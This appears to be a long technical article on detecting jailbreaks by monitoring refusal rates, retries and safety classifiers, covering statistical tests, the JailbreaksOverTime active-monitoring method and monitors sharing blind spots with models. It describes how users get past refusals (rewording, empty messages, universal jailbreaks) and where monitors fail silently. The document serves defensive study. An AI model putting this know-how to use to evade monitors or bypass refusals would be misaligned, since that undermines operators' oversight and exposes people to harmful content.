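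The program doesn't actually look for a drop, since it compares each session with a fixed 5% and not with the user's earlier rate. LLM Armor's example of the user with 10 refusals in 100 requests and then none in 50 does describe one. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of 50 answers in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But the 10% is itself an estimate from 100 requests, and the true rate may be lower. A fairer calculation scatters the ten refusals at random over all 150 requests and gives the chance that every one lands in the first 100:

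(100/150) × (99/149) × … × (91/141) ≈ 1.5%

For a single user, that is unusual enough to investigate. But an operator watching 1,000 users with this history would get about 15 false alarms. If one of the 1,000 had found a jailbreak that removed all refusals, about one alarm in 16 would be correct.

Both calculations also assume that the user keeps asking for similar things. Someone who gets ten refusals while writing a violent crime story and then needs help with a spreadsheet will probably get no more refusals that day. A successful jailbreak can produce the same drop in refusals, so the operator has to read the requests to tell which happened.

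### Several causes of the same fall

The overall refusal rate *R* mixes two rates that can move separately. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, then

*R* = *h* × *r*(harmful) + (1 − *h*) × *r*(harmless)

where *r*(harmful) and *r*(harmless) are the refusal rates on the two kinds of request. In the first row of the table, one request in 200 is harmful, and the model refuses 90% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The 90% is realistic. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, which refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time.

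| Situation | Harmful share | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| Jailbreaks halve refusals of harmful requests | 0.5% | 45% | 0.5% | 0.72% |
| An update halves over-refusals | 0.5% | 90% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| Harmless traffic doubles | 0.25% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.72% |

The dangerous change lowers the refusal rate slightly less than the welcome one does, and about as much as a busy week does. A rise in refusals of harmless requests can also cancel out the fall. If jailbreaks halve refusals of harmful requests while the refusal rate on harmless ones rises from 0.5% to 0.73%, the overall rate stays at 0.95%.

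Providers do cut over-refusals this sharply. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, in addition to the 85% cut in biology. An operator with many programmer users might have seen its overall refusal rate drop within days, and should have read the provider's release notes before looking for an attack.

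Even without competing explanations, the operator would need a lot of traffic to establish that the rate had fallen. To detect a change from *R*₁ to *R*₂ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of seeing a change in either direction when there is none, each of the two periods needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*R*₁(1 − *R*₁) + *R*₂(1 − *R*₂)] / (*R*₁ − *R*₂)²

requests. For the fall from 0.95% to 0.72%, *n* is about 25,700. The shop receives 1,000 requests a day, so it would have to compare almost four weeks before the change with almost four weeks after it. During that time the model would be answering more than half of the harmful requests.

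If the shop could pick out the harmful requests, it would need only about 20 from each period, because a fall from 90% to 45% is large. At five harmful requests a day, collecting 20 takes four days. A classifier that sorts requests by subject could help, but people who write jailbreaks often disguise the subject, and the classifier would put a disguised request in the harmless group. The refusal rate on requests it labels harmful might then stay at 90%.

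### Two hundred jailbreaks in a million requests

A new jailbreak may at first affect far fewer than half of the harmful requests. Consider an assistant that receives a million requests a month and refuses 10,000 of them, or 1%. If 200 additional requests arrive that use a working jailbreak, the number of refusals stays the same, and the rate becomes

10,000 / 1,000,200 ≈ 0.9998%

Chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 0.01 percentage points, 50 times as much. The fall is larger if the same people used to send these 200 requests without a jailbreak and get refusals. Refusals then drop to 9,800, and the rate falls by 0.02 points to 0.98%, still only twice the typical chance variation. Changes in what users ask for can have a much larger effect. In Kireyev's logs of a single GPT-4 Turbo version, the refusal rate tripled in four months, probably mainly because of such changes.

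Calculating the rate separately for each subject reduces this dilution. If the 200 requests all concern one dangerous subject on which the assistant normally receives 1,000 requests and refuses 900, the rate for that subject falls from 90% to 75%. But the operator then has to classify answered requests by subject as well as refused ones, because the rate depends on both. Anthropic's API names the policy area when its filter refuses a request, but provides no such label for answered requests.

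### Failed attempts raise the refusal rate first

People looking for a jailbreak usually fail many times before they succeed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), paid testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's filters for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction. They sent 695,000 queries to a system of the older design and found 13 serious weaknesses, or about one for every 53,000 queries. Many other assistants are far easier to jailbreak, but failed attempts still usually come before a success.

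Suppose 20 people each receive 30 refusals before finding a jailbreak that gets them ten harmful answers. Together they add 600 refusals and 200 harmful answers to the million requests. The refusal rate rises from 1% to 1.06%, so an alarm for falling refusals does not go off. If the 20 then share their prompt, others can use it without the failed attempts. The refusal rate returns to about 1%, and an operator watching it cannot tell whether the attackers succeeded or gave up.

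The security company Tenable (2026) gives the opposite advice to LLM Armor's. It treats a refusal as the early warning, because a determined user will rephrase the request until something works. Its product ignores refusals that occur only because the model lacks the ability, such as when someone asks a text-only model for a video.

Kireyev's data support the reasoning. When users wrote a non-empty message after a refusal, 58% of the messages repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics. After an answer, 6.5% used such tactics. All these conversations began with prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, so the shop should expect lower figures.

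Tenable sells this detection and gives no false positive rate for it, but the formula for *R* allows a rough estimate. In the normal case above, harmful requests account for 0.45 of the 0.95 percentage points, or about 47% of refusals. If the model refused 2% of harmless requests, the figure would be 18%. An alarm with either figure is much better than one that goes off in nearly every session. But not everyone who asks for something harmful goes on to try a jailbreak. Watching refusals can find people who are experimenting with jailbreaks, but it misses anyone who pastes in a prompt that works the first time, because that person never receives a refusal.

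### How often providers' filters block requests

A provider's separate filter may block so little that a fall in refusals would be almost undetectable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filters, trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

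Cunningham and colleagues ran the next version on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes both figures as refusals of harmless queries. That is probably almost right, though a few flagged conversations may have been harmful. If such a filter blocked 0.05% of requests, 99% of 20-request sessions would contain no blocks. To detect a halving of that rate, an operator would need about 94,000 requests before the change and as many after it.

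The new version's flag rate was 87% lower than the older version's refusal rate, with no sign of weaker protection. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. These counts are too small to show that the new filters are stronger, since a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Still, an operator who took the fall in blocks as evidence of jailbreaking would have been wrong.

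More cautious filters block much more. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A rate per session looks higher than a rate per request. If every session had 20 requests and the blocks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.26% of requests. Operators need to know whether a published figure is per session or per request before they use it as a baseline.

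They should also log the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals, because the two can change for different reasons. According to a help page from Anthropic, the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. If the shop connected its assistant to a supplier's pesticide catalogue, blocks might rise without any change in the customers' questions, and they would fall again once the shop removed the catalogue. Anthropic is also making the filters depend on how much it trusts an account, so the shop's test and live accounts might get different results for the same text.

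An operator that runs its own filters in stages has to decide which stage's flags to count as refusals. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, a first stage that used little compute sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, and only the second stage could refuse. Counting the first stage's flags would have overstated the refusal rate perhaps a hundredfold.

### Adding up small deviations

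For changes that affect many users, such as a model update, the operator can use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954 that adds up small deviations until their total is large enough to signal a change. This is better than comparing one month with the next. CUSUM is one way to calculate the running statistic *W* in Xie's description of monitoring.

The shop's assistant normally refuses about 20 of 1,000 requests a day, and chance typically moves the count by four or five. Suppose the shop wants to notice a fall to 14. It takes the midpoint, 17, and each day adds 17 minus the number of refusals *x* to the running total, which may never go below zero:

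*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + 17 − *x*ₜ)

An alarm sounds when *W* exceeds 15. In this made-up series, the refusal rate falls after the fourth day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 21 | 18 | 15 | 19 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| 17 minus refusals | −4 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| *W* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 17 |

The alarm sounds on day 9, although even the lowest daily count, 12 refusals, is less than two standard deviations below normal. A rule that required a single day three standard deviations below normal, or fewer than seven refusals, would not have triggered by then. With these settings, a standard approximation gives less than one false alarm a year and a typical delay of about six days in detecting a fall to 14 refusals a day.

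On days when the shop doesn't get exactly 1,000 requests, it should replace 17 with 1.7% of that day's requests. A change in the kind of request can still set off the alarm. During the sale, a day with 2,000 requests and still only 20 refusals adds 34 − 20 = 14 to *W*, so the alarm sounds by the second day.

### Testing the same stream again and again

Many dashboards repeat an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive. If the refusal rate hasn't changed, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, and twenty independent tests give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A dashboard may run thousands of tests. Because these tests reuse some of the same data, the risk grows more slowly than it would for independent tests, but it keeps growing.

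Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on streams of scores from a judge model. The test compared recent scores with the normal level and ran again at every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. When Li built a change into the streams, the alarm sounded before the change in 16 of 60 cases. A dashboard that tests this way can seem to detect changes quickly because it would often have raised an alarm around that time even without a change.

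Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. Imagine an operator who starts with one unit of play money and bets half of it, before each reply, that refusals have become rarer than the normal 1%. To make the bet fair, an answer multiplies the money by 1.005 and a refusal multiplies it by 0.505. If the refusal rate is still 1%, the expected result of each bet is no gain and no loss:

0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1

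A player who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. The operator can therefore check the total after every reply, sound the alarm when it reaches 20 units, and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. Li's program adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier results, but the 5% limit still holds.

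With the fixed bets above, the money reaches 20 only after 601 answers without a refusal. An operator who decided in advance to check the results only once would need 299. Being free to check at any time roughly doubles the data required, and both numbers are far above the 20 requests in LLM Armor's program. CUSUM offers a weaker guarantee than the betting method, because it limits how often false alarms occur on average but will raise one if it runs long enough.

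### When the judge model changes

A change in the judge model that labels the replies can also lower the counted refusal rate. Suppose the shop's assistant still refuses 2% of requests, but after an update the judge detects only 70% of refusals instead of 95%. The counted rate drops from 1.9% to 1.4%, even though the assistant and its users haven't changed.

Li's method separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of old replies that people have scored. The current judge scores them again at regular intervals. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, any shift in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge. The shop could keep 200 old replies, some of them refusals, and have staff label each one. If the judge marks fewer of the old refusals as refusals than it did last month, the shop should repair the judge before it investigates the assistant.

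The anchors must reveal the change quickly enough. Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 live replies, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five replies, it detected the change in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, detected the same change only 8% of the time on the first dataset and 40% on the second, with a threshold set on separate unchanged streams.

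A stricter judge is harder to deal with because it makes the assistant look worse and may set off the main alarm before the anchors react. Li therefore waited for up to 300 further replies before blaming the assistant. This gave the correct answer in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt, compared with 91 when the wait was 50 replies. The delay matters little when quality declines slowly, but it could matter a great deal during an attack.

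These experiments measured the quality of replies, but the principle also applies to refusals. Old anchors can fail to reveal a judge's mistakes, particularly with refusals. If a new model version declines in words the judge has never seen, the judge may miss these refusals and still label every old one correctly, so the shop should also have staff label a few recent replies each month.

### Why one conversation reveals so little

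LLM Armor's recipe checks for a change within one session. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well such alarms detect another kind of failure. Three models had to track changing facts, such as the stock in several warehouses, through 100-turn conversations. When the whole conversation was in a model's context, its accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

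None of the alarms was reliable. In a replay of an earlier experiment with arithmetic problems, the best setting detected 6.7% of the changes, barely above its 5% false-alarm limit. In the long conversations, measures other than accuracy detected at most 11% of planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns. One reason is that accuracy collapsed before there was any normal behaviour to compare it with. A session that begins with a jailbreak has the same problem, because there is no earlier refusal rate to fall from.

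Comparing replies with each other would have been misleading. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, because the model kept giving the same wrong account of the facts.

In another test, Şenol gave the models a correct summary at each turn, which prevented the collapse. Even though CUSUM monitored accuracy directly, which a real operator wouldn't know, it detected the planned changes in only 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another, partly because its design could not raise an alarm before turn 40. A revised version detected 14 of 18 with the first model but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations without a planned change.

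Short conversations would limit even a well-designed alarm. For a success rate that starts at *p*₀ and falls to *p*₁, Şenol derives the smallest fall *δ* that a simple threshold can detect:

*δ* ≥ (1.64 × *σ*₀ + 0.84 × *σ*₁) / √(*m* × *W*)

Here *W* is the number of recent turns in the average, *m* is the number of conversations combined, and each *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the rate before or after the change. The constants correspond to a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With a starting accuracy of 80% and 20 turns, the smallest detectable fall is about 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six conversations combined, and 5 for 18.

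Refusals are a harder case because a rate of 1% can fall by only one percentage point. Even if a jailbreak removes every refusal, detecting the drop within one session takes about 300 requests. Combining sessions solves this problem when a change affects all of them, as a new model version does. When a jailbreak affects only a few sessions, combining them with the rest dilutes the effect, as with the 200 jailbreaks in a million requests. An operator could combine only sessions that have something in common, such as a new account or a nearly identical opening prompt, but only if it already has some idea of what the attack looks like.

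### Refusals followed by an answer

A refusal followed by a successful retry is a more specific sign that users are getting around refusals than a low refusal rate is. *The Bypass Vocabulary*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends measuring how often users get an answer when they reword a request soon after it is refused. The post presents no data, but the measure has the clear advantage of excluding ordinary questions about deliveries.

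In the earlier example of a million requests with 10,000 refusals, suppose that users normally retry 3,000 times and succeed 300 times, or 10%. If 200 more retries arrive and all succeed because of a new jailbreak, the success rate rises to 500 out of 3,200, or 15.6%, an increase about ten times the typical chance variation. The same 200 requests lower the overall refusal rate by 0.0002 percentage points. A jailbreak that works on the first attempt does not affect the retry success rate, because no refusal comes before it.

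A retry that succeeds after a refusal may be legitimate. For example, a customer might ask which address is on an order, get a refusal, and then explain that the order is their own. The explanation could be true and correct an over-refusal, or it could be a lie told to get someone else's address. The shop can check the account, but the text alone may not show whether the customer is telling the truth.

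Some retries also succeed by chance, as with the prompt that GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who resends it unchanged five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9⁵).

Some users get past refusals by sending an empty message, whether or not they understand why it works. In Kireyev's group of persistent GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 41% of messages sent after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in every other group. The empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check the reply often contained what the model had just refused to provide. Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition, but the user gets the content either way. Software that looks for suspicious wording would miss these messages because they contain no text.

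Larsen's experiment suggests how often models respond differently to the same harmful prompt. Larsen sent each of the 876 prompts to each model 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices). A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, the replies to 18% to 28% of the prompts did not all receive the same label. Even at temperature zero, the labels varied for 5% to 12% of the prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

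The changes were concentrated on requests near the edge of the models' rules. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies received the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Successful retries could therefore rise just because more users are asking for song lyrics. A higher temperature could have the same effect, since the share of prompts with changing labels rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one for the same model.

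The operator can estimate how much luck matters by counting unchanged and reworded retries separately. If 10% of unchanged retries and 12% of reworded ones get an answer, rewording has probably achieved little. If the figures are 10% and 40%, the new wording matters, though some users may have turned a harmful request into a harmless one. To check for this, a judge model or an employee has to compare what the user first asked for with what the model finally supplied. If the user was still asking for the same thing, the operator can send both wordings to the model several times to see whether the new one removes refusals or the user was lucky.

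## JailbreaksOverTime: testing whether a suspect prompt removes refusals

An operator can run a small experiment by sending two wordings of a refused request back to the model. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Julien Piet of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues built a larger version, called active monitoring, that software can run on any suspicious prompt. Because it doesn't require an earlier refusal, it can also find a jailbreak that worked on the first attempt, which a count of successful retries would miss.

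The experiment tests for universal jailbreaks, which are texts that people can combine with almost any harmful request. If a prompt contains one, the same text should also get the model to answer other harmful requests.

### Ten harmful requests and one suspect

Active monitoring first checks each reply with OpenAI's moderation endpoint and keeps only the exchanges whose reply is flagged as harmful. This removes most ordinary traffic with little computation. It also removes failed jailbreaks, which matter less because they produced no harmful reply.

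GPT-4o mini then replaces the request inside the suspected jailbreak with a placeholder, which it did successfully for 95% of the prompts in a separate trial. Software fills the placeholder with each of ten known-harmful requests, covering ten different kinds of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model, Mistral-7B. The researchers chose requests that this model consistently refuses on their own but answers under well-known jailbreaks.

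Finally, the moderation endpoint labels the ten replies by kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and software counts the distinct kinds. A suspect prompt is classed as a jailbreak if its replies cover five or more kinds.

It would be simpler to count harmful replies, but this made-up example shows how that could go wrong:

| Suspect prompt | Harmful replies, of 10 | Distinct kinds of harm | Jailbreak? |
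|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable jailbreak | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Long violent story | 10 | 1 | No |
| Plain harmful question, answered by chance | 1 | 1 | No |

Given the story, the test model ignores each inserted request and continues the plot, so all ten replies are violent. Piet and colleagues often saw models ignore inserted requests when prompts were long or written for a single purpose. A count of harmful replies would rank the story above the real jailbreak.

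The threshold of five also reduces false alarms from chance answers. If the test model had a 10% chance of answering each of the ten requests without a jailbreak, it would answer five or more about one time in 600. If the chance were 30%, it would do so about one time in seven, and active monitoring would raise many false alarms. The test model therefore has to refuse reliably. Mistral didn't always do so, and some of the false alarms in the study came from harmful requests that it answered without a jailbreak.

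### Moving the attack into the probe set

The shop's nightly probes miss jailbreaks that customers discover. Active monitoring copies the attack from live traffic and adds it to a fixed probe set, so changes in what customers ask for still cannot affect the result.

Dilution isn't a problem either, because all ten requests are harmful and the model normally refuses close to 100% of them. If a suspect text cuts that rate to 30%, ten requests are enough to show it, while an operator watching the overall refusal rate might need tens of thousands of requests to see the change. The test should also include the jailbreak because refusals of the same requests without it can be misleading, as they were for GPT-3.5 in March 2023.

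JailbreaksOverTime reports that active monitoring performed equally well throughout its data. The results could still change if an operator replaced the test model or OpenAI updated the moderation endpoint. Rescoring a few old jailbreaks with known scores would reveal such a change, much as anchors reveal a change in a judge model.

Active monitoring can't stop the first harmful reply because it needs that reply before it can begin. Its main use is to show analysts new jailbreaks. To block jailbreaks, the researchers trained a separate detector that takes only the prompt as input.

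### Ten months of jailbreaks, partly simulated

Testing both methods required dated jailbreaks, but privacy rules block access to providers' logs, so the researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries covering February to December 2023. The benign queries are real users' prompts from WildChat.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation of users choosing prompts from JailbreakChat, a now-closed website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site's listings, which contained 76 usable texts, and drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day. On average, half the draws favoured texts with many votes, to imitate newcomers who pick something popular, and half favoured texts whose votes were rising fast, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. The remaining 900 or so jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing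 sites, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

The timeline therefore mainly shows what was popular on one website, which may differ from what people sent to chatbots. Of the 76 texts, 74 were drawn at least once, and each of these appears about 40 times on average, with different requests attached. A detector that has seen a text in March should easily recognise it in April. Real traffic is probably harder because people also edit jailbreaks.

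### What each detector missed

These are the results at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Prompt detector, retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% |
| The same detector, never retrained | 2.0% |
| Active monitoring | 4.1% |
| PromptGuard, a detector from Meta | 13.1% |

The tables and the abstract show that the 4.1% is the share of jailbreaks that active monitoring missed, although one passage of the paper describes it as the true positive rate, which is the share caught. The 4.1% covers only jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures. Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all attempts, including failed ones.

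A false positive rate of 1% is also a bigger problem in practice than in this dataset, where one prompt in six is a jailbreak. When the researchers cleaned the WildChat prompts, they found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700, or 0.27%, counting only those that drew a harmful reply from Mistral. When jailbreaks are that rare, a 1% false positive rate means only about one flag in five is correct, even if the detector catches nearly all jailbreaks. At a rate of 0.1%, almost three in four flags are correct.

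### How detectors age

The researchers trained one detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. An operator would have had no warning, because a missed jailbreak looks like an ordinary request in the log. The number of flags might even have fallen, which an operator could have mistaken for an improvement.

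Weekly retraining almost eliminated the problem. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers treated those labels as correct, added the prompts to the training data and retrained the detector. This worked as well as having people label every prompt. It probably worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so most of each week's prompts were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label them correctly.

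Self-training needs enough human labels at the start. Starting from only one week of labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never retrained, presumably because its own mistakes had become training data. With human labels every week, it would have missed 0.2%. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least certain about didn't help either.

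Self-training also fails when an attack looks completely new. The researchers tested both methods on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, the results were:

| Attack | Active monitoring caught | Retrained detector caught |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

Active monitoring did better because it tests how a text affects refusals, regardless of how the text looks. Most of its misses came from the separation step, where GPT-4o mini had trouble isolating jailbreaks that were partly nonsense.

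The two methods therefore complement each other. About 57% of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed had produced harmful replies, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. Using both raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The gain would probably be larger in a month when a new type of attack appeared.

### Noticing that a detector has aged

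An operator without new labels can still monitor the detector's scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the distribution of each classifier's recent scores with an earlier one. An alarm based on this comparison detected 86.8% of the changes Leong built into the streams. Most of these changes were drastic, with mainly harmful prompts replacing harmless ones. The alarm shows that scores have changed, but not whether the classifier has become less accurate. On varied production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the threshold.

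Leong also describes monitors that fail without raising an error. Three reasoning models used as monitors had a limit of 16 output tokens. Each used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score in 100 attempts. If the operator's software treats an empty reply as "safe", such a monitor will never flag anything.

False positive rates can change too. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested MTK, a detector that reads a model's hidden states. With its threshold set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Piet and colleagues measured false positives on real users' prompts, which makes their figures more credible. But the shop's customers don't write like WildChat's users, so the shop would still have to set its own threshold.

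### Attacks outside the test

*JailbreaksOverTime* leaves out attacks that unfold over several messages. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues write in *Guarding the Guardrails* that most existing defences do too. *SafeDream* (2026) presents a detector for such attacks and tests it on harmless conversations about the same topics, so that it can't succeed just by recognising the topic. Active monitoring would also miss a jailbreak that works for only one request, because it looks for texts that work with many. *JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that attackers don't know about its detector, but an attacker who did could exploit this gap.

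Another weakness is that Mistral-7B stands in for the operator's own model. Some jailbreaks were so long that they nearly filled Mistral's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process. Mistral then wrote little or nothing, and the software counted the reply as harmless. An operator could test suspects on its own model instead, but each suspect takes ten extra calls. The endpoint flagged Mistral's replies to about 1,200 of the WildChat prompts, or 6%. At that rate, 100,000 prompts would require about 60,000 test calls. A model with better safety training should produce far fewer suspects.

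The results also depend on the software that decides whether a reply is harmful. *JailbreaksOverTime* compares several options and chooses OpenAI's endpoint, which wrongly flagged 1.14% of harmless replies in the paper's tests, sometimes because of single words such as "wound". *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight ways of judging whether a jailbreak succeeded and finds large disagreements on the same data. Simple judging prompts and Llama Guard did badly, while more detailed scoring prompts did much better.

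The attacks are from 2023, and models have become harder to jailbreak since. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Attacks that take hours of expert work may look different from texts that people copied from a website, so the slow drift seen in 2023 may not hold in 2026.

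A follow-up paper, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes a different way to detect new attack methods. For each known method, software measures how unusual a prompt's hidden states would be if the prompt came from that method. It averages this over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm when even the best-fitting method fits badly three times in a row. From then on, every prompt in the stream goes to stricter review.

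With this alarm added, MTK stopped 47.1% of otherwise successful attacks, up from 39.7%. A version that uses the whole history of the stream reached 49.7%. The gains were similar with Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's detector. Qian and colleagues did not compare their alarm with active monitoring, and their streams contained only attack prompts. In live traffic, an operator would first have to find the attacks among ordinary requests. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* addresses that harder case by comparing whole batches of prompts with harmless traffic.

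### Monitors and models with the same blind spot

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives operators a reason not to feel doubly reassured when the model refuses few requests and a separate monitor flags few. Karne had a language model write each of 647 harmful requests in three versions, with the same aim but more or less explicit wording. The target model, Gemma-4-31B, received every version eight times. It answered 12 of the requests at least once in their most explicit wording, and 340 in their least explicit. Two automatic graders agreed that most of the newly obtained answers were harmful.

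Karne also tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. For the least explicit wording, they caught requests the model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests it answered. With a second target model, the range for the four text-based monitors was 1.0 to 3.4, so one of them caught both kinds of request at about the same rate.

Suppose an operator's users sent the most explicit versions of their requests one month and the least explicit ones the next. They would be asking for the same things but getting answers to 28 times as many requests. Yet the number of requests the model always declined would fall from 635 to 307, and flags from Qwen3Guard, one of the monitors, would fall from about 640 to 260. Either drop would make it look as if users had started to behave better.

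The two safeguards would also protect less together than their separate results suggest. Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the least explicit requests. If its misses were independent of the model's, about 204 of the 340 answered requests would have got past it, but about 250 did. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors both relying on explicit wording as a sign of harm. Adding monitors that rely on the same sign helps little. Among 344 requests that the model refused when worded explicitly but answered when worded more softly, the best single monitor missed 153. All seven together missed 184 when their combined false-positive rate was limited to the same 1%.

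### What retraining the monitor cost

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on requests in all three wordings and tested it on requests it had not seen:

| Training data | Answered harmful requests caught | Indirectly worded harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
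| The same, plus harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The first retrained version treated indirect wording itself as a sign of harm, because its training data contained such wording only in harmful requests. Adding harmless examples in the same style largely corrected this. But the last version still flagged harmless requests with alarming words, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, 12 times as often as the original did. It was also worse than the previous version at catching harmful requests that used persuasion.

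The false positive rate on ordinary prompts stayed close to 1% throughout, so an operator who measured only that rate would have missed the increase. A pesticide shop would notice the increase quickly, because its customers ask every day about poison and killing.

The monitors in Karne's study check the request, whereas active monitoring starts from the reply, so it might flag a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. But a reworded question contains no reusable jailbreak, so the model would probably refuse the ten test requests and active monitoring would dismiss the case. An operator who uses active monitoring should have someone read a sample of the harmful replies it dismisses.
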